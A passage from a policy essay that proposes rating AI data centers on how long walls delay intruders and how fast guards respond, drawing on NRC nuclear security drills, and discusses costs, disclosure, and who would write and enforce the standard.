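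The calculation applies only if the drills resemble real attacks. Guards shouldn't know when a drill is coming, and some drills should happen at shift changes, at night and in bad weather. The NRC canceled two exercises in 2025 because of the weather, but an attacker might prefer a storm. The clock should stop only when enough responders have arrived to deal with the attackers specified on the certificate, because one guard reaching the door doesn't show that a whole team can get there.

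### A sketch of the certificate

A certificate for one target might contain these entries. The figures are only examples.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Any room that holds checkpoints |
| Attackers | Four outsiders without help from staff |
| Tools | Battery-powered cutting tools, but no explosives |
| Delay after detection | At least 12 minutes on the weakest path, in the building's least secure normal condition |
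| Response time | Eight minutes for an armed team of six |
| Who guarantees the response | The site's guard contractor |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests of barriers, an analysis of all known paths, 59 unannounced drills and one full exercise |
| Valid until | Two years after the assessment, or the next change to the walls, doors or guard contract |

The example leaves a margin of four minutes. Both figures are deliberately cautious, because the 12 minutes end when the intruders reach the room, before they have copied anything.

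A certificate should specify the attackers as well as the minutes of delay. The NRC sets a "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics, and every plant must be able to defend against it. If each AI company chose its own attackers instead, one could be certified for 12 minutes against two people with crowbars while another failed to reach 12 minutes against six people with angle grinders, and buyers might well prefer the first certificate. A government body with access to intelligence should therefore define a few standard attackers for companies to choose from.

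The certificate should also treat theft and sabotage separately. The NRC requires power plants to defend against sabotage, and it requires two fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material to defend against theft as well. An AI site might pass on theft and fail on sabotage, because its model checkpoints are behind several walls and its cooling units are behind one fence.

Failing a test also has to have consequences. Mock attackers defeated the guards in eight NRC exercises from 2018 to 2025, and the NRC classified all eight failures as findings of very low security significance. That may be defensible when plants fix the problem promptly, as the NRC requires. But a customer or government relying on an AI site's pass would expect it to lapse until the operator had fixed the weakness and passed a new test.

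### Would publishing the rating help attackers?

Publishing a site's delay time and the paths into it could help attackers. A team that reads "12 minutes" knows how fast it has to be, and a list of paths would show it where to start. Attackers can learn some of this anyway by watching shift changes or identifying a door from its maker's catalog, but they can't easily find out how long an unfamiliar wall would take to breach or which sensor is unreliable.

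One possible compromise is to follow the NRC, which publishes the number of exercises and failures each year but keeps the inspection procedure and detailed findings confidential. For an AI site, the operator, the model's owner and a government agency could receive the full report, while the public would see only which standard attacker the site had passed against and when the pass expires.

A public pass makes sites without one more attractive targets. This is less harmful than publishing the actual delay and response times, and it puts useful pressure on operators. The larger drawback is that outsiders can't check the assessment and have to trust the assessor, so the assessor's independence matters more than it would for a public report.

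### Construction, fire exits and shared buildings

A certificate can go out of date within weeks at a site that is still growing. At a site with thousands of workers, such as Abilene, one contractor can undo a wall's rating in an afternoon by cutting an opening for cables. It would make sense to certify one hall at a time, once the builders have left it, and to review every later change to its boundary. The NRC already reviews changes to plants' security plans in a similar way. Its inspectors completed 53 of these reviews in 2025 and found no problems. Thiergart and colleagues also want updatable standards for AI sites, which would help when tools improve.

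The growth of these sites is also a reason to start early, because IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank) points out that security is cheaper to build in than to add later. Assessors could start with a desk analysis of the architect's drawings, though certification would have to wait until the building was finished.

Fire safety sets a firmer limit. An operator can't trap its staff to slow a thief, and firefighters need a way in. In many buildings, a fire alarm unlocks electronically controlled doors, so an intruder could open a path by setting off the alarm. Assessors should therefore run at least one test with the fire alarm sounding. They could still give full credit to barriers that nobody has to pass through to escape, such as a locked cage around the storage racks. Where fire rules make an exit the weakest path, the certificate should use the delay measured along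 that path.

In a shared building, it is hard to say who a certificate would belong to. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among a model's users, the company that owns it and the data center's operator, each of whom needs protection from the other two. The operator controls the outer walls and the guards, while the model's owner may control only a cage. A certificate for the cage could count the delay from the outer walls only for people who are not allowed in the building. Another tenant's technician is allowed in, so the delay would start at the cage.

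Some companies also train one model across several data centers. Any of these sites may hold a copy of the weights, so the weights are only as safe from theft as they are at the least secure site. The fiber-optic cables between sites run outside the fences, where no delay rating applies, so the data they carry needs to be encrypted instead.

### What it would cost

The American Security Project estimates that AI data centers need at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defenses by 2030. That total for the whole industry is about 6 percent of the cost of the Abilene site alone. The estimate is rough, since its only footnote cites a general guide to data center prices, and it doesn't separate physical defenses from cyber defenses.

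Keeping four responders on duty around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or 17 people working 40 hours each, and about 20 once holidays and sickness are included. If each costs $150,000 a year, the team costs roughly $3 million a year. That would be a heavy expense for a small data center, but at a $32 billion site the annual expense is less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of construction and equipment. Stronger walls, laboratory tests and exercises would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change whether a company builds the site.

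Delaying construction may be a more serious cost, because leaving a site this expensive idle for a few weeks could cost more than guarding it for years. Assessors would therefore have to work alongside the builders and finish soon after them.

The money might also do more good if spent on cybersecurity. At US nuclear power plants, which already have armed guards, 41 of the 61 security findings in 2025 came from cybersecurity inspections. The count doesn't measure how serious each problem was, and an AI site may have more basic physical weaknesses to fix than a reactor does. But an operator whose network is open to foreign hackers should fix that before building a wall that delays intruders for 30 minutes.

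Objections to cost can weaken a testing program even after it has begun. Lyman says that nuclear plant owners objected for years to the expense of stronger rules and have now won control of the exercises. An AI certificate would need funding and authority that don't disappear when the companies complain.

### Who would write the standard

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for technical standards that the American Security Project understands as meant for military and intelligence use. The group wrote in June 2026 that the government had not yet produced them. If that reading is right, the standards might not cover a company training its own commercial model, even if its weights were just as valuable to a foreign state.

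NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. The draft concludes that AI data centers have no established security standards, guidelines or best practices of their own. It leaves everything beyond the computers to a "correlative initiative," which is where a rule on delay and response would belong. The draft gives no date or leader for that initiative.

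The same month, NIST and a Defense Department computing program organized a workshop that NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes as part of the agency's effort to develop standards. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists two people from that program as chairs of a discussion on facility construction, power, and physical and personnel security. Another session had four talks on construction, physical security and the systems that run the building. None of the four titles mentions delay or response times, though titles are weak evidence of what the speakers said.

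Three items on the agenda could lead to a rule with minutes in it:

- Tomlinson presented a framework for an AI data center security standard. Before co-writing the NIST draft, Tomlinson wrote the gap analysis for the Foundation for American Innovation, which treats frontier training sites as "a distinct class of infrastructure".
- Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented AI705, an adaptation of the SCIF rules for AI data centers. If it keeps their alarm response times, AI sites would have a number for response, though not necessarily for delay.
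- Jair Aguirre of RAND presented an SL3 standard. It could affect more companies in the next few years than SL5 will, and could add the response time that RAND's 2024 description of the level lacks.

The SL5 Task Force has the widest known group of contributors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and national security leaders. They know what operators can build, but the companies among them would have to meet the standard, so someone else should probably choose the attackers and the pass mark.

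IAPS proposes that NIST lead the work on the standard, together with its AI center, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. The standard would start with current best practice and later add levels meant to stop capable states. This order suits a delay rating because operators could begin by timing their responders, which needs only a stopwatch, and add tested walls and full exercises at the higher levels. Governments could then require the standard when they buy computing services or approve exports, and companies could show it to insurers and investors.

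The American Security Project would go further and make AI data centers the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It calls for federal baselines for both physical security and cybersecurity. But in its detailed recommendations, it asks CISA and NIST to publish minimum standards only for cybersecurity, and it doesn't specify who would write the physical baseline, what it would contain or when it would be due. More recently, in the November article *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* from the think tank CSIS, Rajic (2026) urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings that house the internet's data.

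### Who would enforce it

NIST guidance doesn't bind private companies, so they could ignore even a good standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sets out four options for AI developers. The options cover developers' security as a whole, and any of them could include a delay rating.

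| Option | Who checks | Strongest penalty | Expected level of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by the government | Government inspectors and testers | Suspension of operations | High |
| Approval for sales to the government | Outside assessors | Loss of approval | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Outside auditors, with a public register | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
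| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None | Low |

Mitch and colleagues expect the first option to burden companies most. The industry scheme would be easier to start, and its public register would suit a simple pass mark. But companies could leave if the test became too hard, and that risk would push the organizers to test against weaker attackers and allow longer response times. Sales to the government offer a stronger incentive, but only to companies that want them.

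For frontier training sites, the government option fits best if the concern is theft by a state, because only the government knows enough about foreign teams to decide which attackers the walls should stop. The nuclear example shows that this option can also weaken. In June 2026 the NRC proposed security rules intended to reduce the burden on companies while keeping protection adequate (NRC 2026). American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) describes the change as a move from prescriptive rules to performance-based ones, which is the move advocates of delay ratings want for data centers. But performance-based rules depend on independent tests, and the NRC's proposal would let the plants run the tests themselves.
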